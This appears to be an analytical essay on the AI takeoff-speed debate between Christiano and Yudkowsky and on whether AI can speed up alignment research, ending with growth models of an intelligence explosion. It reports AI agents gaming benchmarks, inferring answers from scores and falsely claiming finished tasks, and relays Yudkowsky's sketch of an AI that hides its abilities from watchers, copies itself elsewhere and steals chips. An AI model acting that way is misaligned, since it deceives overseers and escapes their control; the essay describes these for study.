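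Christiano conceded that human evolution, in which one species came to dominate almost everything, fit Yudkowsky's view better than his own, but he thought it was weak evidence about AI for two reasons. First, companies can raise money, hire people and combine into large projects that beat small ones, and nothing similar happened between species. Second, half-finished AI can help people design better AI, which was the stage he cared about most, whereas early humans never helped natural selection design faster animals. He expected AI on the path to general intelligence to be "mediocre before it is great", and he thought the mediocre version would be enormously valuable for speeding up research, starting years before any takeover. Yudkowsky replied that once AI was replacing human designers, it sounded to him as if the world was about to end or already had.

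This part of the argument can now be tested. If Cotra is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of capabilities progress at Anthropic, then AI became valuable to AI research while people were still doing a large part of the work, as Christiano expected. Even then, we wouldn't know how long this stage will last.

The human case is also a poor argument for a single self-improving system. People overtook other species by sharing and accumulating what millions of individuals had learned, while their brains stayed much the same. Yudkowsky counted the whole species as one winner, comparable to a company with no competitors. But the species could equally be compared to a large population of similar AI systems that share their results, which is close to Christiano's automated research labour.

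### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's other main example was AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that in 2017 learned Go entirely by playing against itself. DeepMind's earlier Go programs had studied human games. AlphaGo Zero learned without the tactics humans had accumulated over centuries, and played better after about three days of training. In an essay that year, Yudkowsky presented this as evidence against Hanson's view that a mind's power comes mostly from the particular knowledge it has.

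Yudkowsky drew two further conclusions. The first was that DeepMind had moved far ahead of everyone else with a fairly simple design, without buying components from a large market of suppliers. If others could not copy it, that was because Google had special chips, DeepMind's staff knew how to make published ideas work, or both. The second was that Go programs had improved very quickly. They had never come close to beating a professional, and within about two years they were so strong that further contests with people were pointless. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed. He took it as evidence that capability could rise very quickly without self-improvement, since DeepMind's researchers had improved and simplified the design themselves.

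Self-play contains a small feedback loop, because a stronger player gives itself a stronger opponent to learn from. One participant in the 2022 discussion was willing to call this recursive self-improvement, but noted that the program improved only its training environment. AlphaGo Zero is therefore evidence about speed and about how far one company can get ahead, but not about an AI that redesigns itself.

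Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly overestimated the break in the trend. In the September 2021 exchange he proposed measuring progress in Go against money spent as well as time. He argued that a field should improve abruptly when it moves from a lone programmer to a large DeepMind team, because the effort rises abruptly. He expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars in research by the time AI was close to transforming the world, so no team could make a similar jump by investing in a neglected field. A commenter who defended the Go example in 2022 agreed that it was weaker evidence against Christiano insofar as Go had no economic importance.

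Yudkowsky did not believe that heavy investment would reach every promising idea. In November 2021 he thought he had found a new counterexample in EfficientZero, a system from outside DeepMind that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. He first thought it was 10 to 100 times better than DeepMind's comparable system, in the area of research he considered closest to general AI. If so, he said, it would falsify Christiano's view.

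The result turned out to be less dramatic than it first seemed. The writer Gwern estimated that the older system would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano replied that other methods had brought roughly fourfold and then twofold gains in the preceding years, so another fourfold gain was no great surprise. DeepMind had apparently not put much effort into this measure, and it published similar results almost immediately. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary progress in software and told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning that Christiano's view had predicted the outcome better.

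Yudkowsky himself chose the Atari result as a case where his view and Christiano's seemed to differ, and the apparent jump shrank when people looked into it, though one result can't settle how AI will develop. In the same exchange, Christiano agreed that his view depends on the decisive line of research being mainstream, with more work going into it than went into language models in 2021. A breakthrough in a neglected area would count heavily against his view.

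### Yudkowsky's concession

In another of the 2021 chats, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had relied too much on the abstract idea of self-improvement and had thought too little about how messy it would be to apply. He asked Yudkowsky how much Christiano's arguments had changed his mind. Yudkowsky could not remember Christiano changing it at all, but said that AlphaZero and the success of deep learning had changed it a lot.

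Yudkowsky said his mistake while arguing with Hanson was to look for the most powerful reason AI might improve quickly. He had settled on self-improvement and missed a duller possibility, that developers might make rapid progress by training networks on thousands of specialised chips. In that case Hanson's objections would fail before self-improvement even began. Yudkowsky still thought his arguments about self-improvement were correct, but other developments had come first.

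Ngo answered that such an argument becomes incorrect if it depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else will make it irrelevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly. He also protested that Ngo had misread him, saying he had always meant self-improvement as a way for already very capable AI to go much further, never as the way it would reach human-level generality.

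Other remarks do not fully fit this defence. In a separate discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky said he could now imagine developers scaling a system up to "interesting human+ levels" without self-improvement or the other tricks he had once thought necessary. In its old appeal for funds, the Singularity Institute promised an AI that was both general and self-improving but did not explain which would come first, so the appeal does not settle the matter.

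He made his largest concession in the same remarks. Because capability could rise quickly without self-improvement, he found it more plausible that AI would spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence before a "foom", his word for a sudden runaway rise. He was not sure that this would help anyone, but his view allows for the stage Christiano described, in which many capable systems do research before any is superintelligent.

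Yudkowsky nevertheless considered the history a victory over Hanson. He had told Hanson that a fairly simple design could produce general ability and improve fast, and deep learning needed even less design than he had supposed. He thought the outcome was even further from Hanson's position than his own prediction had been.

This is weaker evidence against Christiano than against Hanson. Christiano also expected progress to come mainly from larger networks and better training, so rapid gains from simple methods are consistent with his view. The evidence against Hanson is itself mixed. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, which is much closer to what Hanson meant by content.

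Yudkowsky also came to think it less likely that a small group would build the decisive system. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked him whether he still expected a group spending a few million dollars a year to overtake labs spending more than a billion. Yudkowsky said this was still possible but not his central expectation, because so many recent results had needed huge amounts of computing power.

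### How soon mediocre becomes great

Yudkowsky still thought that a sufficiently capable AI would foom if its developers lost control of it. Christiano had argued in "Takeoff Speeds" that some AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before any AI was great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the interval might be tiny, like the gap between a nuclear pile just below the critical point and one just above it. He added that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. He suggested that the equivalent for AI might be a month, or even an hour.

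Yudkowsky sketched one way AI could become superintelligent. A company uses an AI on a dozen internal experiments, in one of which it tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The company then sets the next generation to work on its own design, and the result is much better at building AI. The excited developers give it ten times as much computing power. It becomes generally intelligent, notices that people are watching and hides what it can do. It secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on the internet. That version steals more chips and runs its own experiments until it is superintelligent. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility and that his view did not depend on it.

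This sketch begins with automated research labour. The AI works as an assistant in an ordinary company, which pays for the computing power that makes it general. One system carries on alone only later. Christiano's picture and Yudkowsky's could therefore look the same to an outside observer for some time. They differ on whether the assistant stays under human direction for years while its competitors keep up, or escapes within weeks.

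Christiano answered that at some point AI will make the whole field of AI research, people and machines together, twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when its contribution was about as large as theirs, at which point capability would be doubling in about a year. He asked why AI should overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds.

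Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure such rates. He asked exactly when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He also asked whether Christiano's argument required people and AIs to work together. Christiano said it did not, and that the AI could just as well work alone.

His estimate of the pace therefore applies to one system as well as to many, and progress that starts gradually could still become fast. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them would fit within a year, though in practice something would have to interrupt the sequence. Christiano also said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI in research, or were unable to, until it was already very capable, and then began using it.

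### MIRI's case after 2022

MIRI's writers continued to argue that AI would quickly surpass people, but their argument relied less on self-improvement. In April 2023 Bensinger listed ten basic reasons for expecting disaster. He thought that an AI able to match human scientists would surpass them immediately or very soon afterwards. He listed advantages, any of which might be enough, including speed, mathematical ability and the fact that software runs better on more hardware. He also listed skill at improving hardware, but his conclusion did not require an AI to redesign its own mind.

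In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's communications team assembled an online supplement to it. According to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 1*, that chapter discusses what intelligence is, whether machines can become smarter than people, and whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart anything can get. Soares had said that the self-improvement argument was originally meant to answer this last question.

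A reviewer in the law and national security publication Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven and listed three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Christiano's 2022 argument was largely about the last of these questions. A reader could accept everything in the book about superintelligence and still expect years of ordinary, partly automated research to come first.

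### What MIRI accepted, disputed and left open

Soares and Yudkowsky accepted that human developers could produce very powerful AI by ordinary training before it did much to improve itself. This was a change from the expectations of the seed AI years, which Christiano had originally argued against. But they did not accept that the rest of the process would be smooth. Both expected some gain in general ability to matter far more than the gains before it, and Yudkowsky thought the time between useful AI research assistants and an uncontrollable AI might be very short.

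Soares's replies in the 2022 discussion did not address Christiano's claim that companies could share improvements made by AI as they share research now. Yudkowsky's remarks about DeepMind's chips and expertise come closest to answering it, but they are about a lead that human researchers built. MIRI's case for thresholds is therefore mainly about how suddenly capability might rise. It gives little reason to think that a single system, rather than many copies or several competing companies, would make the improvements.

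## Whether AI researchers would speed up alignment work too

The dispute matters for safety because it affects how much help people will have from AI in solving alignment. Christiano took MIRI to believe that explosive self-improvement would come first, in which case people must solve alignment without much of that help. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that if Yudkowsky did not expect this order of events, Yudkowsky's arguments about the problem humans need to solve appeared to be wrong. If AI instead gets better at research gradually, people will have AI assistants for at least part of the work. It then matters how good the assistants are at alignment compared with everything else.

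### Speeding up both kinds of research

In his seventh disagreement with Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He therefore rejected the argument that self-improvement would quickly bring AI to lethal levels of capability. He agreed with Yudkowsky that this does not make the problem go away, since it is not obvious why AI would solve alignment if people can't.

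Suppose that, at the pace of human researchers, dangerous AI is five years away and a solution to alignment is eight years away. If AI doubles the pace of both kinds of research, dangerous AI arrives in two and a half years and the solution in four, which is still too late. Equal acceleration never changes which comes first, though it leaves less time for things AI may not speed up, such as passing laws. A solution that would have come too late can arrive in time only if AI speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, and one that would have come in time can arrive too late only if the reverse is true.

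Slowing capabilities down is another option. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that at every stage, AI has to either advance safety faster than capabilities or help restrain capabilities. Besides alignment research, he wanted AI to help people evaluate risks, coordinate and govern, so that they could hold back more capable systems until it was safe to continue.

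### Why alignment research might be a special case

Eli, a commenter on Christiano's post, suggested that Yudkowsky's view did not depend on AI mastering self-improvement first. As Eli understood it, progress on alignment is "heavily alignment loaded", meaning that the researcher has to be trustworthy, whereas an AI can make AI stronger without caring about alignment. Eli was unsure why Yudkowsky believed this, but one guess was that alignment research involves reasoning about people and about building extremely powerful systems, so even a slightly misaligned AI researcher would have ample opportunity to seize power.

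Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky held this view but doubted that it was Yudkowsky's whole view. Christiano thought it was the consensus on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, but he had not seen a persuasive defence of it.

Another commenter understood the problem as one of rewards. Developers know how to reward an AI for winning at Go, predicting the next word, or producing something a person approves of, but not for doing "actually good alignment research". If they train an AI on approval instead, it will learn to produce whatever its judges like, which will be good research only if the judges can recognise good research.

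Both commenters were interpreting Yudkowsky. Two weeks before Christiano's post, Yudkowsky had written that developers cannot train alignment by running lethally dangerous systems, watching whether the outputs kill or deceive anyone, and correcting the ones that do. He thought they would have to train at a safe level of ability and hope the results carry over to a dangerous level, where he expected many new problems. Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but thought they could learn from experiments and failures before then.

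In a later comment, Yudkowsky illustrated the point about approval with an example. Suppose Open Philanthropy holds essay contests on what it is getting wrong about AI, and its judges always give the prize to somebody who says the risk is even smaller than Open Philanthropy thinks. He asked how anyone could use those judgments to train an AI with better views on alignment than Open Philanthropy's. This objection does not depend on the AI having become capable through self-improvement. Soares did not consider self-improvement the crux either.

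*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by Charlie Griffin of the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why capabilities research may suffer less from this problem. Griffin compares research to drug testing. Testing a drug on patients is the most informative method but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but may mislead. In capabilities research, the effects of even a vague idea eventually show up in benchmark scores or profits, which a company can usually observe without causing a disaster. Researchers can't test a superintelligence's alignment by releasing it, because if it were misaligned, the resulting catastrophe would leave them no chance to correct it. Griffin argues that if this difference persists as AI improves, automated alignment research could fail even if alignment is solvable in principle.

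### Checking research and producing it

Christiano replied that checking research seems "way easier" than producing it, even in alignment, and called this probably the most interesting and perplexing disagreement. If he is right, people can train an AI by judging work they could not have done themselves. He added that AI can help with the checking, by noticing problems in an idea or designing experiments to test it, and that this work does not seem especially hard to check either.

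Some of his arguments did not depend on checking being easier. An AI could do what a human researcher would do, only faster, and he expected early systems to do a lot of this. He also expected AI to work mostly on subtasks set by people or other AIs, so he thought a reward for the end result would matter less. He pointed out that if people cannot recognise good alignment research, their own research suffers too, so alignment may be very difficult without AI being at a particular disadvantage in it.

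The answer about subtasks works best when somebody can tell which subtasks matter and whether the results add up to a safe system, and both are hard research judgments. Christiano's other answers are also weaker if AI makes different mistakes than people do, because human reviewers have learned to look for human mistakes.

Another participant suggested that people who can recognise good alignment research could rate an AI's attempts. A clever enough AI would learn to manipulate its raters, but AI might do good mathematical research long before it was clever enough to take over the world. The participant asked why alignment research should be different, unless it is much harder than mathematics or nobody can recognise good work in it. AI has since produced hundreds of new mathematical results, so the participant was right about mathematics. But a computer can check every step of a formal proof,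 and there is no comparable check on an argument that a new AI is safe.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to whether solutions are easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano thinks they generally are. When Wentworth imagines believing this too, the rest of his picture of AI becomes mostly like Christiano's.

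The answer may depend on the kind of alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith separates out "empirical alignment research", which looks to him like normal science. He is optimistic about evaluating it because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He worries that other parts of alignment research may be harder to evaluate.

### Cheap labour and scarce computing power

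Christiano thought the difficulty of checking probably mattered less than a difference in what the two fields need. He wrote that alignment research needs more labour and capabilities research needs more capital, which in AI largely means computing power. AI researchers would add labour to both fields.

Suppose that a field advances at a speed given by a standard formula from economics, proportional to *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*), where *L* is labour, *C* is computing power, and *a* is between 0 and 1 and higher for fields that depend more on labour. For illustration, let *a* be 0.7 in alignment and 0.3 in capabilities. If AI increases labour tenfold in both fields and computing power stays the same, alignment research goes about five times as fast (10^0.7) and capabilities research about twice as fast (10^0.3).

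Suppose capabilities research doubles in pace, as in Christiano's seventh disagreement, but alignment research speeds up much more. In the earlier example, alignment would then be solved first, in about 1.6 years, and dangerous AI would arrive in two and a half.

This advantage disappears if computing power also grows tenfold, because both fields then go ten times as fast. It also depends on how companies divide their new labour. If a company gives capabilities ten times as much labour but alignment only twice as much, capabilities research goes about 2 times as fast and alignment research about 1.6 times as fast. To keep up, alignment would need at least 2.7 times its old labour. Christiano said that neither the difficulty of checking nor the difference in labour was decisive, and he expected other factors, such as changes in the allocation of labour, to matter more.

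The formula also treats labour and computing power as separate, although AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. And it leaves out the time people spend checking. If people must check all alignment research, and checking was originally a fifth of the work, the field can never go more than five times as fast, however many AI researchers join it. The labour advantage therefore depends partly on who is right in the dispute about checking.

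### Experiments with automated alignment research

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given AI agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels examples, and a larger, stronger model learns from those labels. Many of the labels are wrong, so the agents had to find a training method that still brings out the larger model's abilities.

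The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers 0.5 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, for a combined 800 hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings, and their best method recovered 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

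The comparison with people is rough, because the agents worked far more hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One agent changed its prediction for a single test example, resubmitted the full set, and learned the correct answer from whether the score went up. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, bypassing both of the models they were supposed to be studying.

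Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of data. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one also worked on programming. When they tried another of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspected that they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, but the result leaves unclear how much the agents had discovered about supervision in general.

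The experiment does give some support to Christiano's claim that checking ideas is easier than coming up with them. The researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them themselves. They expected checking to get harder if developers kept rewarding agents only for results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a wider range of problems. These were ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behaviour out of a small model. Every method got about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks, combined so that a method scored zero overall unless it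 improved all of them. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

As a baseline, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, given up to eight hours each, proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look somewhat better than it is.

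The checks were stronger than in the April experiment, and the improvements were not limited to the tests the agents had practised on. For all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case.

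Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it used training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also confirmed the suspected cases, so the count may leave out cheating that the model does not recognise.

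In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. So a weaker AI can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, the score covered only the ten chosen problems, and Sonnet 5 was directly optimising for the kind of test it was judged on.

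The experiments had different results on how much guidance agents need. Wen and colleagues' agents did better when each started from a different broad research direction, because otherwise they converged on a few approaches. In the August experiment, 30 runs that began with a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own.

Both experiments fit Christiano's claim that alignment research can make good use of cheap labour, since small models and short training runs were enough for hundreds of attempts. But Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures might appear only when an AI works independently for days, and that studying them could take many long runs. Alignment research would then need more computing power and could improve more slowly than capabilities research.

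### Alignment work without a score

In these experiments, people chose the problems and the measures of success for the agents. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing good evaluations. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined agents creating new benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal part, particularly in coming up with ideas. Current agents were also not good enough at locating where an AI had cheated, which is one of the checking tasks that Christiano hoped AI would take over.

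Developers can score open-ended work by asking another AI for its opinion. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model receives a short alignment research proposal and plans the best first experiment that a full-time researcher could finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 acts as the expert and criticises the plan, drawing on its general "research taste". This training can teach a model to satisfy the critic, but whether the plans are also good depends on the critic's judgment, so the problem in Yudkowsky's essay contest remains.

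Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the hardest parts of alignment research are of this open-ended kind. They focus on tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what a test on today's models implies about a much more capable one, and combining many results into an overall estimate of whether the next AI is safe.

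Combining results is difficult because all of them can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that ten papers each find a new AI safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about one in ten million. If the 20% is instead the chance that an assumption shared by all ten is false, the chance that all ten are mistaken is 20%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one AI also share their weights and training, and they can produce far more papers than people have time to check.

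Bowkis and colleagues also dispute the idea that AI can do what human researchers do, only faster. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, AI-written alignment research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human work, even without deliberate sabotage.

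Their evidence that AI makes such errors is stronger than their evidence that people will miss them. They cite tests on impossible programming tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. They acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify. To test this, they propose giving agents the records of research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends, and comparing how well agents and people continue the work.

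## What growth models say about the shape of an intelligence explosion

Christiano and the MIRI writers disagreed about how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next, and how soon. A few simple equations can represent both views and show which quantities the dispute depends on. The equations can't settle the dispute, but economists have since tried to estimate some of these quantities from data.

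The criticality threshold, above which each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement (*k* above 1), goes back to Yudkowsky's early writing. In a 2008 passage reprinted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he argued that once an AI rewrites its own ways of thinking, progress should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question as one about the returns an AI gets from investing its abilities in improving itself. He proposed that each side of the debate write down a curve for these returns and state which curves it thought history had already ruled out.

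As Christiano objected, *k* leaves out how long each round takes. Suppose one system has a *k* of 1.1 and completes a round every week, while another has a *k* of 2 and needs a year. After a year the first is finding about 140 times as many improvements per round as at the start, and the second only twice as many. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.)

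### The speed of progress at the handover

One reader of the 2021 conversation between Christiano and Yudkowsky complained that Christiano kept arguing for continuous change and Yudkowsky for sudden events, as though a process could not have both. Water heats up steadily and then boils. The reader suggested a model in which people and AI both improve AI:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* + *bx*

Here *x* is the capability of AI and d*x*/d*t* is how fast it rises. Human researchers add a constant amount, *a*, to that speed. AI adds *bx*, where *b* is the amount added per unit of capability.

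AI matches the human contribution when *x* reaches *a*/*b*. People working alone would take a time of 1/*b* to reach that level. Once AI does nearly all the work, capability takes the same time to multiply by *e* (about 2.7). Christiano used this equality to argue that, at the handover from people to AI, AI will be improving itself on about the same timescale as people had been improving it. If AI could improve itself much faster, it would have overtaken them earlier.

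Suppose *a* is 1 unit of capability a year and *b* is 0.2 per year. AI then matches the human contribution at *x* = 5. People alone would need five years to reach that level, but with growing help from AI it takes about three and a half. By then the pace has doubled from 1 unit a year to 2, and it keeps doubling about every three and a half years, so an observer would notice nothing special when AI's contribution overtakes the human one.

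Now suppose *b* is 12 per year from the start. AI can then multiply its capability by 2.7 every month, but it overtakes the human researchers after only three weeks, when it is still very weak (*x* = 1/12).

For a capable system to cause a sudden takeoff, *b* has to change. If *b* is zero until *x* reaches 5 and then becomes 12, people get to 5 by themselves in five years, at a steady 1 unit a year. The pace then jumps to 61 units a year and keeps climbing, and one year later *x* is above 800,000. In the example with a constant *b* of 0.2, *x* is only about 7 one year after the handover.

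The dispute is thus about whether *b* rises smoothly. MIRI's reasons for expecting a jump came mainly from human evolution. Another participant compared Yudkowsky's view to a locomotive with a part missing. People can push it at one kilometre an hour, and when somebody fits the part it accelerates to a hundred, but it never pulls itself along at a steady twenty. Someone replied that real steam engines developed differently. The first ones wasted most of their fuel and could only work pumps, and engineers improved them several times before an engine could move its own weight. A defender of Yudkowsky's side answered that nuclear bombs also improved enormously, but the first ones were still devastating because their effect depended on physics and not on how they compared with later designs.

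The history of steam power supports Christiano's view of how inventions usually develop, though the bomb was an exception. Neither example is much evidence about *b* for AI.

A smooth rise in *b* can also be fast enough that people would see the change coming but not have long to respond. Suppose *b* starts at 0.01 and doubles every six months. AI matches the human contribution after about two and a half years, when 1/*b* is three years. A year later 1/*b* is nine months, and a year after that it is just over two months.

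Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model, though he usually used more complicated ones in which growth is faster than exponential. If doubling AI's capability more than doubles the speed of progress, each doubling takes less time than the last. Growth is then hyperbolic and would reach infinity on a particular date if nothing interrupted it. He expected this because of the long-run acceleration of economic growth and the returns to past research in computer hardware and software. Another participant asked whether some innovations might strengthen the feedback itself, in which case growth could look hyperbolic for a while and then suddenly become even faster.

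### When AI supplies all the research labour

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson replaced *b* with a quantity that past research can help estimate. They considered what would happen once AI could do every part of AI research, with the supply of chips fixed. All further progress would then come from software, which for them includes network designs, training methods, data and scaffolds.

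One thought experiment starts with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The ideas in its first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would in theory fit within eight months. New ideas get harder to find in both cases, so progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

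The returns to research effort, *r*, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.8, those figures are 2.38 and 1.19.

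The table applies the formula to several values of *r*, on the assumption that the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a 64-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 63 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 9.7 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.6 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3 months |

An *r* of 1 separates progress that speeds up from progress that slows down, much as Yudkowsky hoped *k* would. But values just above and just below 1 give similar results for quite a long time. There is a continuous range between petering out and going FOOM, and software improves very quickly in the middle of it. Eth and Davidson made a similar point about an *r* of 0.7, which they called a "fizzle". Software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They very roughly compared this with the current yearly improvement in leading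 AI systems, including gains from more and better chips. But in their scenario, AI can already do all AI research when that year begins.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson's crudest estimate covered algorithms of all kinds. For problems with large datasets, the typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, though Eth and Davidson advised treating this figure with great caution.

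They gave more weight to work by the research group Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as its measure of effort. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle.

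Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out much of the progress, including better scaffolds and new abilities, and raised their own estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. This last adjustment is a judgment, and it matters more than any of the measurements. In the table, the range from 0.5 to 2 covers everything from a 64-fold improvement in three months to the same improvement in more than five years.

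*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives newer estimates, based on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Its many authors include Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ho and Whitfill found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values below 1.

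To turn these figures into a forecast, Chan and colleagues used a more general formula, in which λ is how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The returns *r* equal λ/β, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. (This is the same as the formula above when λ is 1.) Ho and Whitfill's central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half.

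A λ of 1.40 looks high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. In the standard economic model that Ord describes, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast, so the forecast does not depend heavily on this assumption.

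Other problems could matter more. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting everyone who had published in a field, which misses progress that came from neighbouring fields. Their estimates also cover how efficiently a model can be trained, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently it can be run. And economists have checked such formulas against growth of a few percent a year, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody has tested them at the faster rates they are now used to predict.

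The loop's starting speed matters as much as *r*. Chan and colleagues began with today's doubling time, which resembles Christiano's claim that AI takes over research at about the human pace. Eth and Davidson guessed that software would already be doubling every month or two by the time AI could do all the research, because AI researchers would far outnumber human ones.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. At that rate, the AI workforce could equal 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. This is consistent with Christiano's claim, which is about the moment when AI contributes as much as people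 do, because AI may be contributing far more by the time it can do everything.

### Compute bottlenecks

A company with 20 million AI researchers would not have 20 million times as many chips for their experiments. Whether this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose the two are complements, and research output is their harmonic mean, 2/(1/*L* + 1/*C*), with both starting at 1. Ten times as much labour multiplies output by 1.8, a thousand times as much multiplies it by just under 2, and no amount of labour alone can raise it above 2. If labour and compute are good substitutes, there is no such ceiling. In one standard formula for substitutes, a thousand times as much labour raises output about 270-fold with no extra chips.

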